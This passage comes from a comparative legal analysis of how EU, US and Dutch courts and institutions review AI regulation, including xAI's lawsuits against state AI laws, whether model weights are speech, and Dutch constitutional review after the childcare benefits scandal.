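*Pfizer* (2002) is the main example. The EU had banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster, because bacteria might become resistant and the resistance might spread to humans. Pfizer, the only producer, argued that this risk was unproven, and the EU's own scientific committee had advised against the ban. The General Court upheld the ban. It held that authorities need not wait for full proof of a risk, but must first obtain as thorough a scientific assessment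 as circumstances allow. If they depart from their experts' advice, they must give reasons at a comparable scientific level. The judges checked whether the authorities had met these requirements and would otherwise have intervened only for manifest errors.

In *Blaise* (2019), Mathieu Blaise and twenty other activists were on trial for damaging containers of glyphosate weedkiller in French shops. They argued that the EU's pesticide rules were too weak to satisfy the precautionary principle, partly because manufacturers supplied the safety studies on their own products. The Court again looked only for a manifest error and found none.

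Developers who consider the AI Act excessive and campaigners who consider it too weak would therefore both face a court that is reluctant to replace the legislature's judgment with its own. Critics point out that a threshold of 10^25 operations is crude, but that is not a manifest error if the legislature explained its choice and provided a way to correct it. The legislature did both in the AI Act. A developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission can update the figure.

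### Reviewing the Commission's decisions

The power to update the threshold resembles clause D of the example Act. The Commission updates it by a delegated rule, which the European Parliament or the Council can block. The treaties reserve the essential elements of a subject for legislation, so EU courts can review whether the legislature was allowed to delegate this power. A Dutch court cannot review that question for clause D. A company can also challenge a new threshold directly if it takes effect without a further decision. A lower threshold probably would, because the duty to notify follows automatically from crossing it. The Court would then check whether the Commission had made a manifest error and given proper reasons.

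The Commission can also designate a particular model as one with systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. The developer has a better chance of challenging this decision, because it is addressed to the company, which may therefore sue. The judges can check whether the Commission heard the company's arguments and examined the evidence carefully. A company that does not sue within two months will normally not be allowed to contest the designation later.

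The Commission's most drastic new power is to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In principle, a court reviews such a measure for proportionality, asking whether a milder one, such as an extra safeguard, would have been enough. It also checks whether the evidence is accurate, complete and strong enough to support the conclusion. In a dispute over what a model can do, much would depend on the Commission's own tests, so a developer would want to be able to repeat them.

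Time is the bigger obstacle. Going to court does not suspend the Commission's decision. The president of the General Court can suspend it, but only if waiting would cause serious and irreparable harm, and lost income rarely qualifies. Cases under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the largest online platforms, show how long a challenge can take. The Commission brought Apple's iOS and App Store under that law in September 2023, and Apple lost its challenge only in July 2026 (Digital Journal's *Apple loses challenge against EU digital competition rules* (2026)). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, failed to get a suspension in February 2024 and lost its case that July, after a fast-track procedure that took eight months. A model that returns to the market after eight months, let alone three years, may have no customers left.

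The courts have the most power over fines. The AI Act gives the Court of Justice unlimited jurisdiction over them, so the judges can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. It is a little odd that a developer gets a fuller review of a fine, which can be repaid with interest, than of a measure that can take its product off the market.

People who want the Commission to act more firmly have almost no access to these courts. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed a case by families seeking stricter EU climate targets. It held that the legislation did not concern them individually, even though climate change affected each of them differently. Fifteen months earlier, the claimants in *Urgenda* had obtained an order for stricter targets from Dutch judges. A Dutch foundation that considers the European rules for AI models too weak would therefore do better to sue the Dutch state, even though the state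 has little power left to change those rules.

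## How American courts review AI statutes

American developers can challenge a statute under the national constitution, whereas Dutch developers must rely on a treaty or a European rule. The American challenges usually invoke the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and can often be brought before the law takes effect. Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, sued California, Colorado and Minnesota over AI statutes within seven months. None of the three cases has reached a final judgment, but two of the laws are no longer being enforced as their legislatures wrote them.

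### Who may sue

Federal courts decide only real disputes, so a plaintiff must have standing. It must show that the law injures it, or is about to, and that a court order would help. A developer can sue before breaking the law if it plans to do something the law arguably forbids and faces a credible threat of enforcement. States are largely immune from suits in federal court, so plaintiffs sue the officials who enforce the law, which is why the xAI cases name attorneys general Bonta, Weiser and Ellison as defendants.

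In 2023, Minnesota made it a crime to spread a deepfake, a realistic fake recording, in order to influence an election. The law applies in the 90 days before the vote if the person shown has not consented. Mary Franson, a state legislator, and Christopher Kohls, who makes political parody videos, challenged it together. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, held that Franson had standing to sue, according to Mealey's *8th Circuit Affirms Standing, Denial Of Relief In Political Deepfake Case* (2026). Kohls did not have standing, according to Moreno (2026), in *8th Circ. Lets Stand Minn. Law Banning Election Deepfakes*. He labels his videos as parody, and the law covers only fakes that a reasonable person would take for real.

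The standing rule is harder on people who want stricter AI laws. Privacy First could sue over the SyRI system on behalf of all Dutch citizens, but an American organization normally has to show that the law harms it or one of its members. It would also have few constitutional arguments, because the Supreme Court held in 1989 that the constitution generally does not require a state to protect people from violence by private individuals. An American foundation therefore could not follow *Urgenda* and claim that weak AI rules violate a federal right to life.

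### Suspending a law while the case runs

A constitutional case can take years, so the most important decision often comes in the first months, when the developer asks for a preliminary injunction. The judge considers whether the developer is likely to win, whether it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm, which side would suffer more from a wrong interim decision, and what the public interest requires. If the developer can't wait even a few weeks, it can ask for a temporary restraining order, which lasts only until the judge can hear both sides properly.

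In free-speech cases, whether a court grants a preliminary injunction usually depends on the challenger's likelihood of winning, because the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that losing free speech even briefly is irreparable harm. A company before the EU's General Court cannot rely on a similar rule.

A developer can still be denied an injunction for waiting too long to seek one. Franson had standing, but she asked for an injunction sixteen months after the deepfake law passed, and the Eighth Circuit held that the delay undercut her claim of urgency, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

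xAI ran into the same problem in its own Minnesota case. In May 2026 the state banned "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. The ban applies to website operators and software developers who let users create such images. Of the legislators who voted, 197 supported it and one opposed it, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Penalties can reach $500,000.

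xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the ban took effect, and called it an overbroad restriction on speech and on the tools for making it. Judge Donovan Frank refused a temporary restraining order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He reasoned that a company that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months. He also found that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" towards the state, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a site that tracks challenges to state AI laws. He did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional.

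A party that loses at this stage can appeal immediately. xAI did so the same day, and on 2 October the Eighth Circuit halted the ban during the appeal (MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)). The one-sentence order gave no reasons (Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS).

The order therefore does not settle whether a better-drafted ban would survive a court challenge. It is also unclear how many companies the order protects. News reports describe the whole ban as on hold, but xAI had asked the trial judge only to stop enforcement against itself. In June 2025 the Supreme Court held that federal judges should normally protect only the parties who sue, so another company with a similar image generator may need to file its own lawsuit.

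### How good a reason the state needs

Whether a law survives depends largely on the level of scrutiny, meaning how strong a justification the court demands. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes the three standards that courts use for laws compelling companies to publish something. Courts apply a much weaker test, called rational-basis review, to laws that burden neither speech nor another fundamental right.

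| Level of scrutiny | Typical subject | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Laws that restrict or dictate speech because of its content | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |
| Intermediate scrutiny (*Central Hudson*) | Commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary |
| *Zauderer* review | Required product information that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
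| Rational-basis review | Ordinary economic regulation | The law has some legitimate purpose that it could plausibly serve |

Laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Kohls, who had no standing in Minnesota, won his California challenge under this test. He had posted a parody campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and Governor Newsom said such videos should be illegal. In September 2024 Newsom signed AB 2839, which let people sue over materially deceptive election content. On 2 October 2024, a month before the presidential election, a federal judge blocked nearly all of it. The judge accepted that deepfakes could harm elections but found the law far broader than necessary, partly because people could answer a false video with true information. He struck the law down in August 2025.

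Courts have a harder time choosing a test when a law requires speech. A duty to publish dictates content, which points to strict scrutiny, but courts do not usually treat mandatory ingredient lists and financial statements as censorship. How courts review AI transparency laws depends on whether a safety report resembles those disclosures.

### X.AI v. Bonta

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including where the data came from, whether it is under copyright, whether it contains personal information and when the developer collected it. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 2022, including free ones. It applies to companies of any size, unlike most of SB 53.

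xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It argued that the law forces it to speak and favours certain viewpoints, that disclosing trade secrets destroys its property without compensation, and that terms such as "dataset" are unconstitutionally vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment*, a post on a blog by law professors, reproduces much of his reasoning.

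Bernal first asked whether the required summary was commercial speech. The narrowest definition covers only speech that proposes a sale, such as an advertisement, which a data summary does not do. But the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and eight other western states, has also treated disclosures that inform people about actual or potential transactions as commercial speech. Bernal thought AB 2013 required this kind of disclosure, because someone choosing an AI model may want to know, for example, whether its developer trained it on medical data.

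xAI had replied that the real purpose was political, and pointed to a passage about biased data in the legislature's analysis of the bill. Bernal found that the passage came from a trade-union federation that supported the bill, not from a legislator or the text of the law.

Bernal then chose between the two tests for commercial speech. He was inclined to see the summaries as factual and uncontroversial, which would have satisfied *Zauderer*. But that 1985 case concerned a lawyer's misleading advertisement, and the Supreme Court has rarely used the test outside that setting, so he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test. He did not accept that the summaries would be useless to every consumer, but he thought evidence might later show that they had little value or that the law demanded more than it needed to. xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but an injunction requires a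 likelihood.

The vagueness claim failed partly because xAI had used the word "dataset" with ease throughout its own complaint. The law's list of topics also clarifies what "high-level summary" means. Because xAI challenged the law only as it applied to xAI, it could not rely on doubts about kinds of systems it had not shown it had.

California won, but on grounds that give other companies reason to sue. A ruling under *Zauderer* would have protected most factual disclosure laws, whereas under *Central Hudson* a company can contest each required disclosure, including whether the state needs it.

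The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information would end. xAI wants strict scrutiny and argues that even partly disclosing its sources would show rivals what data to collect. The state replies that xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to publish. The court had not ruled by 28 November. The trial judge has paused his part of the case, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

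The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization, has sided with the state. Its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the institute's brief to the court, in which it argues that accurate information about commercial products helps the public and that requiring companies to disclose it deserves only relaxed review. The institute's position rests on a tension in the First Amendment, which protects people who want to receive information as well as companies that would rather not give it.

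### What the appeal could mean for safety frameworks

AB 2013 has little to do with catastrophic risk, but it raises the same legal question as SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, quotes opponents of the suit who think xAI will probably lose but fear a broad ruling. Such a ruling from the Ninth Circuit would bind federal trial judges in California and directly threaten SB 53. Judges in New York and Illinois answer to other appeals courts and could disagree, although they would probably take the Ninth Circuit's reasoning seriously.

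If the court applied *Zauderer*, most of SB 53 would survive. The transparency report requires facts such as a model's intended uses, and New York's disclosure statement requires names and addresses. Under *Central Hudson*, the states would have to justify the details of each duty. California could argue that people need to know how a company protects model weights that a thief could turn into a weapon. But its stated interest in AB 2013 is helping consumers choose a product, and few people choose a chatbot based on its developer's server security. California would do better to rely on public safety, a weightier interest but one less closely connected to a commercial transaction.

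Strict scrutiny would put the safety frameworks in serious danger, and Ninth Circuit precedents show how a court could come to apply it. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report how they moderate hate speech and misinformation. It suggested that a state could require companies to publish their existing policies, but this law also made them take positions on disputed political topics. The court blocked another law that required online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because it made businesses "opine" on harmful content.

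SB 53 requires a company to publish its safety framework in its own words, which resembles disclosing an existing policy. But it also requires the company to assess catastrophic risk as the state defines it, and whether AI poses that risk is controversial. Sokhansanj and Arnold point out that courts have rejected cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. They read the cases as showing that courts are more suspicious of disclosures that make a company criticize its own product than of those that explain how the product works.

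The closest parallel came in November 2026, when the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's climate disclosure laws. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, the state may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but the court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. Reporting a model's release date is like counting a company's own emissions, while assessing the chance that a model escapes control is more like assessing a company's exposure to climate change. SB 53's defenders can argue that a developer knows its own models far better than a retailer knows the future climate.

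Illinois's audit duty is probably safer than the frameworks. Hiring an auditor and giving it access to company records is conduct rather than speech, and the state could keep that duty even if a court ruled that the company need not publish the results. The duty to report serious incidents to the state could also survive, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain severability clauses.

### The suit against Colorado

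Colorado's SB 24-205, adopted in 2024, regulated the use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit, and required developers and users to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued in April 2026. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, the company claimed that the law compelled speech, discriminated between viewpoints, burdened interstate commerce, was too vague and violated equal protection.

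On 24 April the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side. This was the Trump administration's first court action against a state AI law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Both plaintiffs objected that the law required developers to build in "state-enforced orthodoxy" about diversity, because it banned discrimination but allowed the use of AI to increase diversity. The federal government later supported xAI in Minnesota too (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). A developer suing a state may therefore have the federal government as an ally, which has its own reasons for wanting fewer state laws.

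Colorado's attorney general joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a pause, because the legislature was already negotiating a replacement. On 27 April a magistrate judge suspended enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's future request for an injunction. xAI would file that request after the state issued final rules for the Act or any replacement, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

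On 14 May Colorado repealed the law and adopted a narrower one, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The lawsuit was only one reason. Governor Jared Polis had wanted changes since he signed the original in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once. The original law never took effect, and no judge decided whether it was constitutional.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the case was still pending in October. The state's rules were then still a draft, so xAI's deadline for a new request had apparently not begun to run. Mills describes enforcement of the new law as suspended too, but business groups are not relying on the suspension. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked the state on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve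 months to comply. The attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and that offer would not bind anyone later.

### Whether model weights are speech

Existing state laws mostly require companies to publish information. A licence like clause A would stop them from publishing, and American courts have been most hostile to that kind of law. But the First Amendment matters only if publishing weights counts as speech or something close to it.

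Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights. Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They looked for restrictions on dangerous models that courts would uphold. They think the First Amendment probably does protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write them as text, teach them in courses and discuss them with each other. They argue that weights are instructions to a machine, and that nobody discusses trillions of parameters one by one.

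They rely on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who as a graduate student in the 1990s wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it, and posting it online could count as exporting it. Bernstein objected that he could not teach his own algorithm or discuss it at conferences without permission. A federal district court agreed in 1996 that his program was speech, and a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him in 1999. The panel's decision concerned source code, the version that programmers read and write. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the version that only a computer reads, which they argue the panel did not protect.

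The decision has limited force in either direction. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling as precedent when it agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel, and the government relaxed its export rules before the rehearing.

Two other appeals courts gave code more protection than Mark and Scher would like. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that source code is protected because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In 2001 the Second Circuit considered a case in which a hacker magazine had posted online a program that removed copy protection from DVDs. It held that a program can be speech even though it makes a machine do something, much as a recipe is still speech although the cook needs an oven. But it upheld an order to take the program down because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed.

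People who think the First Amendment protects weights can build on these rulings. They can point out that a music file also consists of numbers that only a machine can play, and that a ban on distributing it would undoubtedly restrict expression. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of pharmacies' prescription records, and observed that creating and spreading information is speech. A table of prescriptions is hardly more expressive than a file of weights. The reply to the music comparison is that a music file contains a particular song, whereas weights contain no particular text.

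Mark and Scher themselves mention another objection, that a language model's function is to produce language and so cannot be separated from expression. They accept that the constitution probably protects what people write with a model, as an amplified form of their own speech, even if the model has no rights of its own. A restriction on weights would then resemble a restriction on printing presses. The constitution also protects readers. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad, although the foreign senders had essentially no constitutional rights.

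The comparison with the press is strong for a model that mostly writes essays and weaker for one that operates other people's computers. A court would not have to treat all weights alike. It could follow the DVD ruling, treat publication as partly expressive, and apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that targets dangerous functions. That seems more likely than a complete victory for the developer or a ruling that weights have no protection, and the parties would then argue mainly about the state's evidence of what the model can do.

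### Licences and secret research

Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds of prior restraint. A classic prior restraint forbids the publication of particular information, and courts presume it unconstitutional. In 1931 the Supreme Court reversed an order that had shut down a Minneapolis newspaper for attacking local officials. In 1971 it refused to stop *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read this case law as requiring the government to show that publication poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

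They place secrecy for AI research in this category. Their model is the Atomic Energy Act, under which certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private researcher discovers it. Courts have said little about whether that is constitutional, partly because a trial over a leak can reveal more secrets than the leak did. In the best-known case, in 1979, a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court decided it.

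A secrecy rule for AI research would be harder to defend. A more efficient training method can help someone build a dangerous model, but only after they have spent a lot of money and made many further choices, so the threat is neither direct nor immediate. A paper explaining how to strip the safeguards from a model already running in power stations would come closer to meeting the standard. Mark and Scher concede that such a rule would depend on convincing a court that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, meets the standard. Academic research would have the strongest protection, and commercial research possibly somewhat less.

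An administrative prior restraint is a licensing system. Courts are suspicious of these too, but accept some. In 1965 the Supreme Court reviewed a Maryland law that required a censor board to approve films before cinemas could show them. It struck the law down and explained that, under a valid one, the censor must decide within a short, fixed time, then go to court and prove its case, and a judge must review the decision promptly. In a 1988 case about newspaper racks on pavements, the Court added that a mayor may not have unlimited discretion over permits for spreading speech.

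Mark and Scher think a licence for releasing AI models would probably survive under this framework even if weights are speech, because the approval system they imagine has set procedures and lets companies appeal. Their prediction is reasonable for a carefully drafted statute, but a licence that depends on predicting what strangers will do with a model is harder to decide quickly than one for a film, which a censor can watch.

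### Congress and the agencies

The major questions doctrine would be an obstacle for an American president who wanted to license AI models without a new law. Under this Supreme Court doctrine, an agency may decide matters of vast economic and political importance only if Congress has clearly authorized it. The Court used it in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's authority over power plants. Since 2024, judges have also stopped deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Mark and Scher therefore conclude that Congress would have to pass a new act before any agency could license AI models.

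Mark and Scher consider administrative law the largest obstacle to licensing, ahead of free speech. An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, collect comments and respond to them, and companies can then challenge the final rule in court. By the time a threshold has survived this process, developers may be building models in a different way. Mark and Scher see less danger in the constitutional right to due process, provided that the law makes clear what a company is entitled to and from when. If the law promises a licence to anyone who passes certain tests, the agency cannot refuse one without a fair procedure.

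An American court, unlike a Dutch one, could also ask whether clause D delegates too much power to the minister. The Supreme Court requires only that Congress give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and it has not struck down a federal statute on this ground since 1935. Clause D gives no such principle, but adding a sentence about keeping the thresholds in line with the risk of catastrophic harm would probably meet the requirement.

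### Clause A: the licence for publishing weights

If an American legislature adopted clause A, a developer could sue before applying for a licence, without showing that the licensing authority had ever refused anyone. The developer would argue that the clause gives the authority unlimited discretion because it sets no criteria or deadlines. The same omission counts against the clause in Europe. If publishing weights is even partly expressive, the clause would probably fail on this ground, and a judge could suspend it before it stopped any release.

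The legislature could repair the clause by requiring a decision within thirty days, listing dangerous capabilities as the only grounds for refusal, and providing a quick hearing before a judge. The state could then argue for intermediate scrutiny because the compute threshold is unrelated to content. Its best evidence would be tests showing that a particular model helps with attacks and that no safeguard survives once anyone can alter the weights.

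The grounds for refusal would matter as much as they would under Article 7 of the Dutch constitution. If the authority refused a licence because the model gives racist or politically slanted answers, a court would almost certainly apply strict scrutiny and block the refusal. It would be a closer case if the authority refused because the model explains how to make a nerve agent. Chemistry textbooks are fully protected, but a state has a compelling interest in preventing mass murder, and it could try to show that the model does much more than repeat the textbook.

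If a court decided instead that weights are not speech, clause A would need only a plausible reason, and it would survive as written.

### Clause B: the cap on training runs

Clause B burdens developers more than clause A does, but American courts would probably review it more leniently. Running chips is conduct, and legislatures routinely limit the use of electricity, land and dangerous materials without triggering free-speech review. Under rational-basis review, the state would not need evidence that large training runs are dangerous, as long as legislators could reasonably have thought they were.

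A developer would answer that nobody can publish a model without training it first. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the large quantities of ink and paper that newspapers use, because it singled out the press. A cap that applies only to training AI models also singles out one kind of producer. The state could reply that the cap covers models that fold proteins as well as models that write text, and that its purpose is to prevent danger, not to restrict opinion. The breadth that made clause B hard to justify under EU law would help the state here.

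A company could also argue that a law violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A rule that limits how owners use their property can count as a taking, depending on the financial loss, what the owner could reasonably expect when it invested, and the character of the measure. A company with a new data centre would face much the same difficulties as under the European Convention. Its chips would have even less protection than its land, since the Supreme Court observed in 1992 that owners of movable goods should expect that new rules may make them worthless. As under the Convention, a company that won would normally receive money, and the cap would stay in place.

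A state cap on training would face the interstate-commerce argument that xAI raised in Colorado, but a federal cap would not, because the constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between the states. Courts infer from this power that a state may not favour its own businesses or burden trade excessively. A cap on training within one state treats local and outside companies alike. If the state also banned the sale of models trained above the cap elsewhere, developers would argue that it was trying to regulate the whole country. But in 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law banning the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, although nearly all the pigs lived in other states.

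The developer's main hope in a state case would be political help from the federal government. The Justice Department could join the suit, as it did in Colorado, or Congress could pass a law that overrides the state's.

### Clause C: the duty to publish a safety framework

The objection to clause C was weak under the European Convention, but the same clause would face a serious challenge in the United States. The outcome would depend on the level of scrutiny that the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court applies. If the courts treat a framework as commercial speech, the state has a good chance of keeping the clause, especially if companies may leave out trade secrets. The state would probably lose if they see the framework as a forced opinion about a controversial danger.

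Clause C's wording would also cause trouble because it requires only "a safety framework". Judge Bernal accepted California's "high-level summary" because twelve topics explained what it meant. Under clause C, a developer could argue that it cannot know whether two pages are enough to avoid a fine. The legislature could solve this by listing required topics, such as who decides on a release and which tests the company runs beforehand. It would have to avoid asking how likely the company thinks a catastrophe is, because that question would give the developer its best argument for strict scrutiny.

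## Checks before a Dutch statute takes effect, and the plan to lift the ban

If an American legislature words clause C badly, a company can ask a court to stop it within weeks. A Dutch company cannot challenge an Act under the Dutch constitution, so somebody has to find any constitutional fault before the Act takes effect. When the government kept the review ban in 1983, it argued that enough people already looked for such faults. According to the government's memorandum, the checks it had in mind were the work of civil servants and ministers on a bill, the advice of the Council of State, the debate in parliament and comments from outside government.

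### Vetting in the ministries

The ministry responsible for a subject writes the bill. For the example Act, that would probably be the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The Ministry of Justice and Security then checks the general quality of a selection of bills, and the Ministry of the Interior checks whether they are compatible with the constitution.

The interior ministry used to check whether a bill was constitutional only when the officials handling it asked. Interior minister Frank Rijkaart described a stricter method to the lower house on 28 January 2026, in Ministerie van BZK's *Reikwijdte van artikel 68 Grondwet* (2026). The ministry now also picks bills itself, using fixed criteria, and has more staff for the work. When a bill goes to the cabinet, the accompanying papers must state any constitutional objections the ministry has.

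The last change probably matters most, because ministers now know before they approve a bill if a colleague's lawyers doubt it. But the interior ministry still cannot stop a bill. Its minister can object in cabinet, where ministers decide together and most have already agreed to the policy. The ministry also revised its handbook on constitutional vetting, which now takes drafters through the check step by step. The handbook is guidance from one ministry, and according to an internal note of November 2025 (Ministerie van BZK, 2025), the minister's predecessor chose not to put it before the cabinet.

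The ministry vets bills and orders in council, which are delegated rules made by the government as a whole. The letter does not extend this vetting to regulations that a single minister signs. Clause D lets "the minister" change thresholds, so a much lower licence threshold could take effect without the interior ministry's lawyers having seen it. A court could still test that regulation afterwards.

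### The Council of State's advice

The government must ask the advisory division of the Council of State for advice on nearly every bill before sending it to parliament. The division examines whether the bill conflicts with the constitution, treaties or EU law, whether the government has analysed the problem properly, and whether the law will work. Its advice ends with one of four conclusions, ranging from no comments to a recommendation not to introduce the bill. After either of the two most negative conclusions, the cabinet must discuss the bill again. The government must answer the advice in writing and publish both documents. It may then go ahead even if the advice was negative, as it did when it abolished the penalty payments in asylum cases.

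A tax bill shows how detailed the advice can be. The government wants to replace the tax on savings that the Supreme Court rejected in 2021 with a tax on people's real returns. While that bill was before the Senate, the upper house, the government drafted a second bill to amend it. The advisory division objected to the second bill on 28 October 2026, in Raad van State's *Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), because for two years some assets would fall under one system and the rest under another, without a clear reason for the difference. Running both systems would take 252 full-time staff and cost about €31 million extra, and the tax administration considered the plan unworkable for 2028. The division concluded that introducing it then would be irresponsible.

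For clause A, the division would have to consider whether Article 7 of the constitution, which forbids most permission requirements for publishing, covers model weights. Its answer might be the only official legal opinion, because courts cannot give one. But the division would write it before the Act existed, without a hearing where a developer and the state could challenge each other's evidence.

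The division also advises on the bill as the government drafted it. If a member of the lower house added clause B's cap on training runs by amendment, the house could ask the Council of State for further advice but would not have to.

### Parliament and public consultation

Ministries usually publish a draft bill online for at least four weeks, and anyone may comment. The ministry then summarizes the main responses and explains what it did with them. Respondents cannot stop a bill, and the government can skip the consultation if it is in a hurry. Large AI companies have staff who follow these consultations, whereas a university research group may not hear of a licence requirement until it applies to them.

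Only parliament can stop a bill. The lower house can amend or reject it, and the Senate can only accept or reject it as a whole. A constitutional amendment pending since 2023, which the Montesquieu Instituut lists among the current proposals, would let the Senate send bills back. Members of both chambers may raise constitutional objections, but they don't have to settle them before they vote. They also vote on the bill as a whole, so a member who has doubts about one clause but wants the rest may well vote in favour.

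The lower house has tried to improve this by setting up a temporary committee on fundamental rights and constitutional review, which advises the house's specialist committees on selected bills. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van de tijdelijke commissie Grondrechten en constitutionele toetsing*, the committee gained only limited experience before the early election of October 2025 but concluded that its advice strengthened the house's work as legislator. The house has since restarted the committee, which, like the Council of State, can only advise.

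A minister, a party and a chamber of parliament can therefore all see a constitutional problem in a bill and still support it for political reasons. They also judge the text before anyone has applied it, so they can easily miss a rule that works badly in particular cases, as the Dutch learned from a benefit for working parents.

### The childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can get back part of their childcare costs from the state. The tax administration pays the benefit in advance, based on an estimate, and settles the difference later. Under a 2005 statute on income-related benefits, parents who had received too much owed the full amount to be recovered. The Childcare Act linked the benefit to parents' actual childcare costs.

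The tax administration read these rules as all or nothing. Parents who could not prove that they had paid their own share of the costs lost the benefit for the whole year. If a mother received €12,000 and could not show that she had paid €500 of her own contribution, the tax administration would demand back the full €12,000, even though her child had gone to daycare all year and the daycare centre had received the money.

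Officials became stricter from 2013, when reports of organized benefit fraud led politicians to demand tougher enforcement. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, without establishing what each parent had done. They also refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence, often on weak evidence. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the tax administration had used applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way, including in a model that selected applications for extra checks.

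Families ended up with debts of tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes, jobs or marriages. Authorities placed more than a thousand children from affected families in care, although how far the debts contributed is disputed. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee reported that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed not only ministers and officials but also parliament for passing harsh legislation and the administrative courts for upholding it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the next month, and the state promised each recognized victim at least €30,000.

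Parents had gone to court throughout those years, and most had lost. The judicial division of the Council of State had accepted the tax administration's reading that the law left no room for a milder outcome. On 23 October 2019 it reversed its position, although Parliament had not rewritten the rules. It ruled that the tax administration could pay benefit for the part of the costs that parents had proved, and that it had to weigh a parent's interests before demanding everything back.

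In November 2021 the division published a review of its own rulings and acknowledged that it should have changed its approach earlier. Its chair, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologized. The district courts had published a similar review a month before, acknowledging that they had followed the strict line for too long and given parents too little protection.

The scandal badly weakened the 1983 argument. Civil servants, the Council of State and both chambers had all handled the legislation, and none prevented an outcome that almost everyone later called unjust. The Dutch government now accepts that the argument has become less convincing.

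But it is weaker evidence against the review ban itself, because the judges could have adopted their 2019 reading years earlier without testing the statute against anything. They could also have used the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights. Supporters of reform can reply that the ban has an effect beyond its literal text, because it accustoms judges to leaving hard outcomes to parliament. The Dutch government also observes that Article 120 shapes the relationship between legislature and judge in this way, though nobody can measure how much it contributed to these rulings.

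### The Halsema bill

The idea of letting judges test statutes against fundamental rights was much older than the scandal. In 1991 the government of Ruud Lubbers proposed giving this power only to the Supreme Court, which would use it at the request of other courts. That plan was not carried out. In 2002 Femke Halsema, a member of the lower house for the green party GroenLinks, introduced a bill to let every court test statutes against a list of classic rights, which protect citizens from the state, and a few related provisions.

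A constitutional amendment goes through two rounds of votes, called readings. Halsema's bill passed its first reading in the lower house in 2004. The Senate narrowly approved it in 2008, although the government opposed the bill because it thought the legislature should guard the constitution.

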